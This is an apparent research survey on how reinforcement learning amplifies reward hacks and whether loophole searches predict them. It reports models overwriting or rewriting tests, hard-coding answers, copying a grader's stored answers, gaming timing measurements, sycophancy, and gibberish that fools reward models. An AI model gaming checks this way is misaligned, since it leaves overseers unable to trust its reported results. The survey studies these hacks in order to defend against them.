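An adversarial search succeeds when it finds one high-scoring response, while training favors behavior that raises the average score across prompts. Suppose a phrase adds five points on one prompt in 50 and subtracts half a point on the others. A search would find a five-point exploit, but a policy that always used the phrase would lose 0.39 points on average. Training would therefore discourage the phrase unless the policy could learn to use it only on the prompts where it raises the score.

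A verifier's average error rate can be misleading in a similar way. Rad and colleagues show that if a verifier accepts wrong answers at random, training still eliminates those answers, as long as the verifier accepts correct ones more often. Random errors mostly slow learning down. But a verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers might instead always accept one kind of wrong answer and reject all others. The policy can then learn to give that kind of answer, even though the average error rate is the same.

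An exploit's advantage also shrinks as the policy's honest answers improve. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives the gradient for an option as its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's average reward. An exploit that scores 5 has an advantage of about 5 when ordinary answers score 0, but only about 1 after the policy learns to write honest answers that score 4. A search usually compares an exploit with a fixed response, so it does not account for the improvement in honest answers.

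Finally, training changes which outputs a policy is likely to sample, and it can narrow their range. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model, found that removing the KL penalty made the policy's entropy (the variety of its outputs) collapse, after which the reward crashed. A policy that has settled on one way of answering will rarely find a second exploit. Training can also shift a policy towards strange outputs. In *Kevin* (2025), a model being trained to write code for graphics processors began producing nonsensical, repetitive outputs, which the researchers attributed to instability rather than a flaw in the reward.

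There is some evidence that training adds few correct reasoning paths beyond those the starting model could already sample. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes that after training with verifiable rewards, models' reasoning paths were all within the starting model's sampling distribution. Part of its evidence is a comparison of how probable the trained model's answers were under the starting model, using two AIME problems with 16 answers each. That is a small sample, and the result may not hold for hacks.

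### How the gibberish study reached its exploits

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, an attacker trained with ordinary GRPO learned to produce text that no policy would normally write, which seems at first to contradict the explanation above. The successful responses consist of repeated programming terms and fragments of several languages. The attacker had access only to the reward model's scores, not its weights or gradients.

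Training reached different outputs because a mapping scrambled the attacker's tokens before the reward model scored them. One version used a fixed random shuffle of the vocabulary. In the other, the attacker and the reward model came from different model families, and the mapping decoded the attacker's token numbers using the reward model's vocabulary. Both mappings gave some gibberish the high starting probability that fluent text usually has.

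Shuffling the vocabulary also made some high-scoring gibberish likely enough to sample. Before training, the responses averaged a score of −18.15, but nine of the 800 (1.125%) already scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. After training, all 800 did. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* therefore fits the growth model above, because reinforcement learning amplified responses that the shuffled vocabulary had made likely enough to sample. The paper also trained the policy on 10,000 prompts and tested it on 100 others, so the exploits it learned work across prompts. An ordinary policy would lack only a high enough initial probability of producing them.

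The best gibberish scored 26.3 points more than GPT-5's answers on average, a lead worth 52.6 nats when the penalty coefficient β is 0.5. For a given 2,048-token response to reach even odds with ordinary answers that score as well as GPT-5's, its negative log-probability under the starting policy would have to be less than 0.026 nats per token, which means predicting each token with a probability of about 97%. Language models predict repeated text well, and many variants of the gibberish might work, but this condition is still very demanding. At β = 0.05, the limit rises to 0.26 nats per token, which repetitive text might meet. The main obstacle is then that the policy would have to sample the gibberish in the first place.

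Short gibberish is easier for a policy to reach than long gibberish. A response consisting of a single unlikely symbol might have a log-probability of −10 nats under the reference model, and a five-point reward lead at β = 0.5 would raise it to even odds. That may be why the policies in Huang and colleagues' experiment could learn to answer with single symbols, while nobody has reported an ordinary policy that learned 2,048 tokens of optimised nonsense. An exploit's length is a better guide to whether a policy can reach it than its resemblance to language.

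### Best-of-n sampling, between a search and training

Best-of-n sampling is a search for high scores, but it draws its candidates from the policy. If an exploit has probability p and outscores everything else, the chance that best-of-n returns it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

which is never more than np. For an exploit at one in 1,000, this is 1.6% with 16 samples and 63% with 1,000. Reaching the 96% from the KL example takes about 3,100 samples. Unlike training, best-of-n cannot raise the exploit's probability more than n-fold, however large its lead. Finding the 100-token string would take around e^1000 samples.

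Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic comparison between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward and trained smaller reward models, of up to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy against the smaller models by each method. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the true reward well:

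best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β are fitted constants, separate for each method (this β is not the penalty weight). In both cases the true reward rises and then falls. The best-of-n formula, which they had fitted with n up to 1,000, also predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence from the initial policy than best-of-n did to get the same effect. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 10 nats at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n searches "very locally around the initial policy", while each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy produced by the previous step. When they compared the methods at equal reward model scores, the true rewards were much more similar, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

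That similarity suggests a team could forecast over-optimisation with little compute by running best-of-n before training and finding the reward model score at which the true reward starts to fall. But Gao and colleagues compared scores, not the content of the responses, so the two methods could have lost the same amount of true reward through different exploits.

Later work has mostly confirmed the link between best-of-n and the KL-penalised optimum. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites proofs that the two become equivalent in the limit, and that best-of-n hacks the reward when n is large. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a reward model of 70 billion parameters as the true reward. They found that the gain in true reward grows roughly as

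√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of human-style comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL budget. A budget much larger than log M risks over-optimisation without adding to the gain. With their largest dataset of 300,000 comparisons, log M is 12.6 nats. This is the same order of magnitude as best-of-60,000, and far below the 1,000 nats of the token string.

The law held for both best-of-n and "policy tilting", which applies the exponential formula directly. But tilting is an idealised form of reinforcement learning. It leaves out the repeated sampling and shared parameters of an actual run, which could lead a policy to exploits that best-of-n would miss.

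One comparison of image generators suggests that training adapts to the reward in a way that selection does not. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), people judged whether images matched their prompts. Of the images they judged correct, a detector-based reward passed 85.6% of those from a model after reinforcement learning, but only 61.8% of those that best-of-16 had selected from the original model. The trained model had apparently learned to draw objects in a way the detector recognised. However, a judge other than the detector had selected the best-of-16 images, so selecting with the detector would presumably have narrowed the gap.

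Best-of-n sampling is a good way to find exploits that a policy already produces fairly often. Finding none in 1,000 samples per prompt is evidence against exploits that occur more than roughly once in 1,000 samples. It is much weaker evidence against rarer ones, which training can still make more common over many steps.

### What an unreachable exploit is still worth

Adversarial search is still useful. Even if no current policy would write a given exploit, it proves that the reward model's worst error is at least as large as the error it exposes, and this remains true for every future policy. A failed search, however, does not put an upper limit on the worst error, as the empty sentence that Qwen rewarded showed.

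Very large errors also matter because they can outweigh the KL penalty. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* cites a demonstration that RLHF can still produce reward hacking despite this penalty when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size grows. A team should therefore worry about a probe that finds a lead of 500 points where others find five, even if the response looks impossible to sample.

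A stronger policy may reach more outputs than the calculation suggests. The figure of 10 nats per token applies if the policy has to find the string by chance, one token at a time. A policy that had read about the exploit, or could work it out from a description of the scorer, might write it deliberately. The total would then come mainly from the decision to cheat, and could be a few nats. Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model on purpose, and that their scaling laws might not hold for models that could.

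The little evidence they had on size points the other way. A policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion, and its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. But both were small models from 2022 that could not plausibly have planned an exploit, so this is weak evidence about current models.

Longer training also lets the policy reach more outputs, as would a larger step size. Deng and colleagues found that changing the learning rate, the number of samples or the order of the training problems could greatly alter when hacking became dominant, even with the same starting policy. A policy may therefore reach an exploit in one run that it could not reach in another.

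A team could make its probe results more useful by reporting each exploit's log-probability under the starting policy next to its score. Computing this for a specific string takes one pass through the model, and the team can compare the result with ΔR/β for the planned run. If an exploit has many variants, the log-probability of one string understates the danger, so the team should estimate the exploit's total probability by sampling instead. Even so, if two exploits have the same reward lead but log-probabilities of −10 and −1,000 nats, the team should usually repair the more probable one first.

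## Does a hack's frequency in the starting model predict whether training amplifies it?

Within a single training setup, the more often the starting policy produces an exploit, the sooner training tends to amplify it. The clearest evidence is a small experiment by Prime Intellect, which secretly rewarded a language model for using a particular word. Frequency predicts amplification much less well across setups that differ in the intended task, the competing exploits or the model.

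### Rewarding a single word

Prime Intellect asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for stories about an ancient forest. Each training run rewarded stories that contained one chosen word, such as "copper", which the prompt never mentioned. The prompt set no other requirements, so the reward effectively measured only whether the word appeared. Each run lasted 100 steps, with 128 responses per step.

The last two columns of this table give predictions from two of the growth models derived earlier, both scaled to match the result for "forgotten". In the simplest model, the log-odds of the exploit grow at a constant rate. In the GRPO model, growth is slower while the exploit is rare.

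| Word | Baseline frequency | Expected uses in first 128 responses | Actual steps to 50% | Simplest model | GRPO model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 | 18 | 27 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 | 24 | 51 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 | 26 | 62 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | Over 100 | 29 | 88 |

The simplest model works for "midnight" but predicts far too fast a rise for the rarer words. If the model were right, dividing the number of steps by the starting log-odds against the word would give the same number for every word. The result is about 4.4 for "forgotten" and "midnight", about 8 for "ocean" and "copper", and over 15 for "Tuesday", which had reached only 47.7% of responses at step 100.

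Sampling probably explains much of the delay. At its starting frequency, "Tuesday" appears in about one batch in five, so the wait for its first appearance is only about five steps. The next few batches, however, will probably contain no more examples to reinforce. The GRPO model accounts for this, and its predictions are closer for the three rarest words but worse for "midnight". A plain policy gradient, scaled the same way, would take over 400 steps to reach 50% for "Tuesday", which looks much too slow. Five runs are too few to show which model is right, but they are evidence against the constant-rate model.

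Prime Intellect reads the results slightly differently. It finds that each doubling of the frequency saves three to five steps above a baseline of about 1%, but that the relationship flattens below 1% because the early search for examples takes up most of the time. It seems right about the search, but only "ocean" and "copper" fit the claim that the relationship flattens. "Ocean" is about a third as common as "midnight" and took 26 steps longer, while "Tuesday" is half as common as "copper" and took at least 55 steps longer. Overall, halving the frequency adds more steps below 1% than above it.

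The baseline frequencies are also uncertain. All six are whole multiples of 1/640, which suggests a sample of 640 responses in which "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. A 95% confidence interval for one appearance in 640 runs from about 0.004% to 0.9%, so the ranking of these three words by frequency is uncertain too. For comparison, Deng and colleagues drew 1,024 responses per problem to estimate starting rates in one of their coding environments.

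"Tuesday" may also have been slow because the policy seems to have learned to tell a different kind of story, in which a weekday made sense, and that could take longer than adding a word. Rewarding "Tuesday" increased the share of stories containing "iron" by 20 percentage points and "seven" by 12. Copper fits easily into a forest story, as the metal of a key or the colour of a leaf, and rewarding it hardly changed the other words.

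Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity makes a hack safe, but even "Tuesday" would appear about 20 times in a run of 12,800 responses if training changed nothing. The experiment shows that exploits rare enough to escape a quick check can still become dominant, but it provides little evidence about those that a run would probably never sample, such as the optimised strings that token attacks find.

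The source also warrants some caution. Prime Intellect sells reinforcement learning services, and the same post launches a programme of sponsored experiments on its platform, so the company benefits if small, inexpensive experiments look informative. But it has released the environment, which makes the results easy to check.

### The same hack with easier and harder tasks

In a second set of runs, the prompts asked for short texts that met specific requirements, such as having exactly five sentences and no commas. The hidden word was "silver". The reward was

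(1 − w) · honest score + w · hidden score

where w is the weight on the hidden word. Prime Intellect kept the prompts the same and changed how it calculated the honest score. The baseline frequency of "silver" should therefore have been the same in every run.

| What the honest score required | Honest score during training | Steps until half of responses contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Passing every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
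| Passing the easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Passing any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | 0.67 → 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | 0.72 → 0.9 | 77 |

The hack took over soonest when the honest task was out of reach, and latest when the policy could still improve at it. Prime Intellect explains this as competition between the two parts of the reward. Suppose w is 0.2, so that "silver" earns 0.2 and the checks are weighted 0.8. A response that contains "silver" and passes 60% of the checks scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.68. An honest response that passes 90% scores 0.72, so training favours it. If the honest reward requires passing every check and the policy never does, responses with "silver" earn 0.2 and all others earn 0, so training can reinforce only the hack. The same is true when every response already has a perfect honest score.

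The slowest and fastest of the five runs differ by 39 steps, although a forecast based only on frequency would have given the same time for all five. That gap is larger than the 34 steps between "forgotten" and "copper", even though "forgotten" was 25 times as common as "copper". The exact order of the five runs is less reliable, because there is only one figure per setting and the two tasks with room for improvement differ by 19 steps.

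A related test by Prime Intellect suggests that a probe can mislead anyone using it to check a repair. Prime Intellect added a rule against words containing the letter "v", so any response with "silver" failed a check. A probe would have found that the hack's lead had shrunk, but in training the rule encouraged the hack, apparently because so many ordinary words contain a "v" that the honest score could no longer rise much.

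Telling the model not to write about metals also made the hack take off sooner, at step 41 instead of 64, and at step 53 instead of 66 in a 3-billion-parameter model. Prime Intellect suspects that mentioning metals made "silver" more likely. If so, this is an effect of baseline frequency, and counting the word in the starting model's responses to each prompt would confirm it without any training.

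Deng and colleagues found similar effects in coding. A policy with a higher initial rate of hacking could reach onset, the point at which half its responses are hacks, much later than one with a lower rate. Training on easy problems first led to earlier onset than many other orders. They suggest this is because correct solutions are rare once the run reaches the hard problems, and so compete only weakly with hacks. Drawing more responses per problem could also speed up hacking.

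### When the rarer exploit wins

Training can also amplify a rarer exploit over a more common one. In the coding environment where hard-coded answers could pass, Deng and colleagues found that among programs that passed only the prompt's example tests, genuine but mistaken attempts were relatively common and hard-coded ones were much rarer. Both earned the same reward, but hard-coding came to dominate during training.

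This may be because hard-coding works on almost any problem with visible examples, while a mistaken algorithm passes only on particular problems. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested a version of this idea in a very small model that answers 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. The accepted wrong answer was different for every problem in some runs and the same for all 64 in others. A probe would find the same verifier error rate in both cases, and the starting policy's hacking rate was nearly the same.

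Suppose the verifier accepts "17" as the answer to 7 × 8 but rejects it for the other 63 problems. Training lowers the probability of "17" on those 63 problems. This also makes "17" less likely for 7 × 8, because the model uses shared parameters across problems. If the verifier accepts "17" everywhere, training on each problem raises its probability.

At the start, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the probability that the policy gave to accepted answers. This share fell to 2.5% when each problem had a different wrong answer. When every problem had the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16.0% on average, which is not clearly different from the start. At three times the learning rate, the shared wrong answer's share rose by 60 percentage points and increased in all ten runs, while the share of wrong answers accepted on only one problem still fell. When Li, Pandey and Chen gave each problem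 its own copy of the model, the number of problems that shared a wrong answer no longer mattered.

They also compared two repairs that removed equal numbers of accepted errors, which a tester who counts errors would have rated equally. At the higher learning rate, removing the shared wrong answer left the policy's true accuracy 38 percentage points higher than removing the scattered wrong answers did.

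The model has only about 100,000 parameters, and at even higher learning rates, answers accepted on just a single problem also became more common. Still, the result suggests that, besides an exploit's overall frequency, a probe report could include how many prompts the policy uses it on and how many of those uses earn reward.

### A few hacks in the supervised data

Developers usually train a model on example responses before reinforcement learning, and those examples can change how often it hacks. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a number puzzle. The policy has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test. It can cheat by changing the target in the first file or by rewriting the test in the second to always pass. Either way it gets the full reward for passing, and a separate check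 reveals whether it solved the original puzzle.

Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters using reinforcement learning, and two learned to cheat. In a follow-up, they first trained the other six on 15,599 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini. All of the examples had passed the test, but in about 190 of them (1.2%), o4-mini had cheated without being asked to.

After supervised training on the same contaminated examples, the models still cheated almost 0% of the time. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate above 80% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all.

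A control run shows that the cheating examples caused the cheating, at least for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When Khalifa and colleagues removed them and repeated the same reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero and the policy solved about 78% of the puzzles. *Where the goblins came from* describes a similar filter that OpenAI used in production. After finding that a reward signal had favoured words such as "goblin", OpenAI removed the signal and filtered out training data containing such words. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used these words more than its predecessor did.

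Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheating examples while keeping the total at 2,000. In all three models tested, cheating grew more slowly with a 5% share than with 10% or 20%. In Llama-3.2-3B, cheating eventually reached around 80% with all three shares, which fits the view that rare hacks only take longer to spread. The results for the two Qwen models fit that view less well, because cheating with a 5% share levelled off at about 19% in one and 40% in the other, while the larger shares brought both to around 45–52%.

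These percentages describe the supervised data, which can differ from how often the starting policy cheated. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct cheated about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning alone, compared with 19% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model after supervised training with 5% cheating examples. The other 95% of the examples taught the second model to solve puzzles honestly, which may have given it a stronger alternative to the hack.

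The supervised data may also affect which exploit the policy learns. After training on o4-mini's examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated almost exclusively by rewriting the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had seen no examples, always changed the target and never the test. The models also differ in size, so the supervised data may not explain the difference. Anyone who read the two files could have found both loopholes, but the reward gives no reason to expect the policy to learn one rather than the other. Counting each type of cheating in the starting policy's responses might have predicted which one it would learn.

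### Documents that describe the hacks

A model can also learn about a hack without seeing examples of it in use. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom) describes a test of this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025). In one version of the study, a model first trained on synthetic documents about reward hacks, then went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks where those hacks worked. The model learned to hack, and then also behaved badly in unrelated tests.

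In 2026, Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models. They trained two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models on about 70,000 documents they had written, such as fake news articles and blog posts. The documents described three ways to make a program pass its tests without solving the problem, such as exiting the program before the tests ran. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the trained models mentioned one of the three hacks 25–30% of the time, compared with 0–7% for the original models.

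Before reinforcement learning, knowing about the hacks rarely led the models to use them. On coding problems with no hints, the original models never hacked, and the trained ones did so extremely rarely. Reinforcement learning then produced frequent hacking in both runs of both Olmo models, but not in either GPT-OSS model. Neither knowledge of the hacks nor a rare tendency to use them was enough to predict which models would learn them. The results may have differed because the GPT-OSS models had already been through OpenAI's post-training, while the Olmo models had not been through any.

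The setup also had to favour exploration. Golechha and colleagues drew more responses per problem and loosened the limit on how much an update could raise a response's probability. They also switched to harder problems, on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only about 5%, and report that this made hacking more consistent. This agrees with the "silver" runs, where the hack spread fastest when the model could not do the honest task.

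In a further set of runs, which began with a configuration mistake, the prompt described the hacks and told the document-trained models not to use them. All four models, including both GPT-OSS models, then learned to hack. Before reinforcement learning, the document-trained GPT-OSS models had already attempted the hacks more often than the original models when a prompt described them. A team measuring baseline frequency should therefore use the exact prompts planned for training, because a rate measured without the description would have missed this difference.

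## Do loopholes found by searching a code verifier match those a trained model uses?

For code verifiers, a search would have listed most of the loopholes that policies are known to have learned, along with many that policies don't use. A model can be good at finding loopholes when asked and still not exploit them unprompted during training. A search can also miss incorrect programs that pass the verifier by accident.

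### Finding a loophole when asked and using it unasked

The clearest comparison comes from *Investigating reward hacking* by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The group built a test set called djinn, with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed verifier, and a secure verifier checks whether the program solves the problem. Some flaws are trivial to exploit, such as accepting any program that contains a certain comment, while others are difficult even for the best open coding models. Every problem description includes a hint, disguised as a specification, log or error message, that would let a careful reader work out the exploit.

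The researchers first used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They varied the mix of exploits, the training settings and whether the model got feedback on a first attempt. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In one example run, the gap between the flawed and secure verifiers' rewards grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Even that gap overstates the hacking, because many honest attempts with bugs also passed the flawed verifier.

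EleutherAI then switched to supervised training on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested the models on the other 13 types. When prompted to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of them. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in under 5%. Searching with either model would therefore have been about equally productive, even though GPT-OSS was much more likely to use exploits unprompted.

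EleutherAI suspects that the same reluctance explains why Qwen learned to hack so slowly under reinforcement learning. That is plausible, but the study has no matching reinforcement learning run with GPT-OSS, so it can't show that a model's unprompted hacking rate predicts how fast it learns to hack.

### A loophole that works on every problem

EleutherAI dropped Qwen 3 4B from the study partly because it failed to find many types of exploit. But the same model quickly learned to hack in the coding environment introduced in *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, where it can overwrite the tests that evaluate its program. The prompt doesn't mention this loophole, which is the same kind as the run_tests() one in *SimHack*.

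In the first runs with this environment, in late 2025, the starting policy hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses, or about one attempt every four steps at 256 responses per step. The policy was hacking regularly within 80 to 100 steps, and by the end of training it hacked 79% of the test problems. On another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but also overwrote the tests. Policies trained without the loophole almost never hacked.

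One likely reason for the difference from djinn is that a single trick worked on every problem. In djinn, learning one exploit helps only with the fraction of problems that have the matching flawed verifier. Li, Pandey and Chen found something similar in their multiplication experiment, where wrong answers shared across problems did better than scattered ones. EleutherAI also suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalise hacking across coding problems.

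The two experiments also differ in model size, training settings and prompts, so this explanation needs a direct test. A team could train the same Qwen model on djinn problems that all have one exploit type, then repeat the run with the usual mixture. EleutherAI tried several mixtures but doesn't say whether any had just one type.

### The obvious version and the disguised one

A small arithmetic experiment from 2026 shows how a policy can learn one version of a loophole but not another. The checker accepted both the correct answer and the number you get by treating every minus sign as a plus, so for 25 − 12 it would accept 13 or 37. A policy with 0.5 billion parameters never exploited this bug, so training had nothing to reinforce.

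The experimenter then made the bug easier to exploit by printing the wrong number in the prompt as a previous attempt's answer, adding an example that copied it, and lengthening the sums. Within about five training steps, the policy copied the number every time, and its true accuracy fell from 64% to 0%.

In another run, the checker also required a few lines of working but didn't check that they were right. The policy could still have earned the reward by writing plausible steps and ending with the printed number, but it never learned to do this. The hack rate reached 6% once before falling back, and true accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. Anyone reading the checker's code would have listed this disguised hack along with the bare copy. However, this was one very small model with a single run per setting, and a stronger policy might well try the disguised hack.

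Conversely, a policy sometimes learns a hack that is hard to find by reading code. *Gaia2* (2026) is a benchmark for AI agents whose verifier uses a language model to judge some of the agent's actions. When the researchers used this verifier as a training reward, the agent learned to fill its actions with strings that looked like increasingly complex code, and the judge accepted them. Adding a style check stopped the hack. The weakness was in how the judge reacted to certain text, which wasn't visible in the verifier's code. The researchers also test the verifier by editing correct actions in ways that should or shouldn't change its verdict, but this would reveal the hack only if one of the edits inserted similar code-like strings.

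### The list depends on who searches

How many loopholes a search finds depends heavily on the model that searches. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude models to write wrong patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with tests. A task counted as hackable if a patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the developers' own fix. Claude Sonnet 4 found 22.4% of the tasks hackable. With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 57.8% on average over three runs. Each run found 28 or 29 hackable tasks, but together they found 35, so a single run misses some loopholes even with the stronger model.

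Searchers also report loopholes that aren't real. When Rajan withheld part of the developers' fix from Sonnet 5.5, 31% of its "exploits" that passed the tests were the correct fix. A team that relied on the tests alone to confirm exploits would have wasted time repairing tests that already worked.

Models can sometimes find loopholes without seeing the verifier's code. In an audit described in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three frontier models tried to hack 1,860 tasks without seeing the code and succeeded on 409 of them (22%). The same task often had several exploits, and blocking one could leave others open. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, proposes fuzzing verifiers (running them on many generated inputs) before training, to find flaws such as accepting printed output as proof of correctness. Ray presents this as a diagnostic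 that needs no trained policy, so the results don't show which of these flaws a policy would learn to exploit.

Rajan comes closer to a comparison by examining data that developers had used to train a coding agent. The developers had kept each example, a record of an agent's work, because the agent's patch passed the tests. Of 873 patches that differed from the reference fix and could be compared with it by running both, 19.4% behaved differently from it on a case that the task described. Some of those differences were harmless, and a language model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. In a second dataset, the figure was 5.4%. No person checked these judgements.

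Some of the wrong fixes looked like the searchers' exploits, which were patches tailored to the tests, such as ones that worked only for the exact file names a test used. One patch in the training data included a special case for the exact path its test checked, and another detected the test's random numbers and returned stored answers. But other patches were just carelessly written or incomplete, such as one that loaded 400 of the 589 components it should have. A model asked to cheat might never write a patch like that, but reinforcement learning with the same tests would reward it.

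Rajan doesn't report how many wrong fixes there were of each kind, and the searchers worked on different tasks, so we can't calculate the overlap. The patches also came from filtered examples for supervised training, not from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. They show which wrong programs can pass the tests when nobody is trying to cheat, but not which ones reinforcement learning would have made more common.

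Leaderboard results are only weak evidence that models use the loopholes a search finds, partly because a model that passes a hackable task may have solved it honestly. Sonnet 5.5, the searcher, hacked some SWE-bench tasks in its first run. Across 134 public submissions, models passed those tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap arose because the searcher could pass those tasks at all, whether honestly or not. When Rajan compared them with random sets of tasks that the searcher could pass, the remaining difference was weak (p = 0.09, or 0.014 when he pooled three runs).

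On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, a single round of attacks hacked 9 of 112 tasks (8%), but a language model judged only 12 of 1,344 passing leaderboard patches (under 1%) to be wrong. The models that wrote these patches presumably had little reason to look for loopholes in tasks they could solve, and a policy trained on those tasks might behave differently.

### Asking the policy to announce its cheats

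A team could also search for loopholes with a practice run of reinforcement learning. In one proposal, the team prompts the policy to look for unintended exploits, use any it finds, and write "CHEAT:" with an explanation each time. The team then searches the responses for that label, checks which exploits are real, and fixes them. It repeats this until the policy finds no new exploits, then starts the main training run with an ordinary prompt.

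This method is appealing because training rewards the exploits that work, and the label makes them easy to find. But the only reported test was informal. The method worked in one environment, and the test did not compare the announced exploits with those a policy learned under an ordinary prompt.

In the djinn results, Qwen 3 policies learned to hack when told to look for exploits but hardly at all otherwise. This suggests that a practice run with such instructions would sometimes reveal exploits that the real run might never reach. The extra exploits matter little if they are easy to fix.

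A more serious problem is that a policy can't report a hack it doesn't recognise as one. In later work on djinn, EleutherAI examined GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning at several points during supervised training on exploits. At one early checkpoint, 35 of the 56 exploits followed reasoning that contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". Later in training, this was true of only 32 of 192. EleutherAI describes the early exploits as looking accidental. A prompt that asks for cheats might lead the model to identify more of them, and searching for keywords is a crude way to judge intent. Still, training could reinforce such exploits before the policy describes them as cheating.

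Flattery would probably be even harder to detect this way. The second environment in *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* is a medical conversation in which the policy gets some of its reward for being sycophantic. A policy that already flatters users might do so more often without adopting a new strategy that it could state in its output.

### Do models trained by reinforcement learning use more loopholes?

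*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested how often 13 finished models exploit loopholes when nobody asks them to. The models worked as agents on multi-step tasks, such as cleaning data or making a program faster. The prompt described only the task, and an automatic classifier identified exploits from logs of the models' actions. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

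The most informative comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which have the same architecture and pretraining. V3 exploited loopholes only 0.6% of the time. According to Thaman, V3's later training focused on supervised examples, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

R1-Zero and V3 share a base model, so model size and pretraining data can't explain the difference between them. But as Thaman acknowledges, comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. V3 was also trained on supervised examples that R1-Zero wasn't, and these may have taught it to follow instructions as intended. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, one with a verifier that has loopholes and the other with a secure verifier.

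V3's 0.6% rate is also based on very few exploits. Its 95% confidence interval, 0.1% to 2.6%, matches two exploits in 275 observations. Thaman also reports V3's rate for each of four task families, all between 0.4% and 0.8%. These can't be simple proportions of the sample described in the paper, because ten instances of a six-step family give only 60 steps, and a single exploit would already be 1.7%. The breakdown therefore shouldn't count as four separate confirmations. The overall difference is still convincing, because R1-Zero's interval is 10.0% to 18.5%.

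The main limitation for predictive validity is that nobody searched R1-Zero's training verifiers for loopholes. The benchmark shows that the model exploits loopholes in new environments, but not whether it learned to do so by exploiting its training rewards, or which of them it exploited.

A searcher with access to the same files as the models would probably have found two of the loopholes they used in the benchmark. R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions and found that it never opened one of the required files, so the model left that file empty and made up its results. OpenAI's o3 found the grader's stored answers in a nearby folder and copied them.

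The same is likely true of some hacks seen in other evaluations. Thaman cites reports by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, that o3 gamed how its performance was timed or measured, and saw similar behaviour in the benchmark's performance tasks. A searcher could notice this weakness by checking whether the program being timed can change the measurement. But checking whether a search would have found known hacks only tests for misses. It doesn't measure how many other loopholes the search would have listed that no model used.

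To close the loopholes, Thaman restricted access to files, moved the grader out of the model's reach, verified each step and randomised intermediate outputs. Together, these changes reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). A team could choose these general precautions by inspecting the environment. But Thaman did not train the models in the repaired environment, so the result doesn't show which remaining loopholes they would have learned to exploit through reinforcement learning.

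The benchmark also has harder versions of its tasks, which contain the same loopholes but take more work to solve honestly. All 13 models exploited loopholes more often on these versions. V3's rate rose from 0.6% to 3.9%, R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 22.3%, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0% to 1.2%. A loophole search would find the same loopholes in both versions. As in Prime Intellect's "silver" runs, how often a model hacks depends partly on how hard it is to earn the reward honestly.

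### Turning a list of loopholes into a forecast

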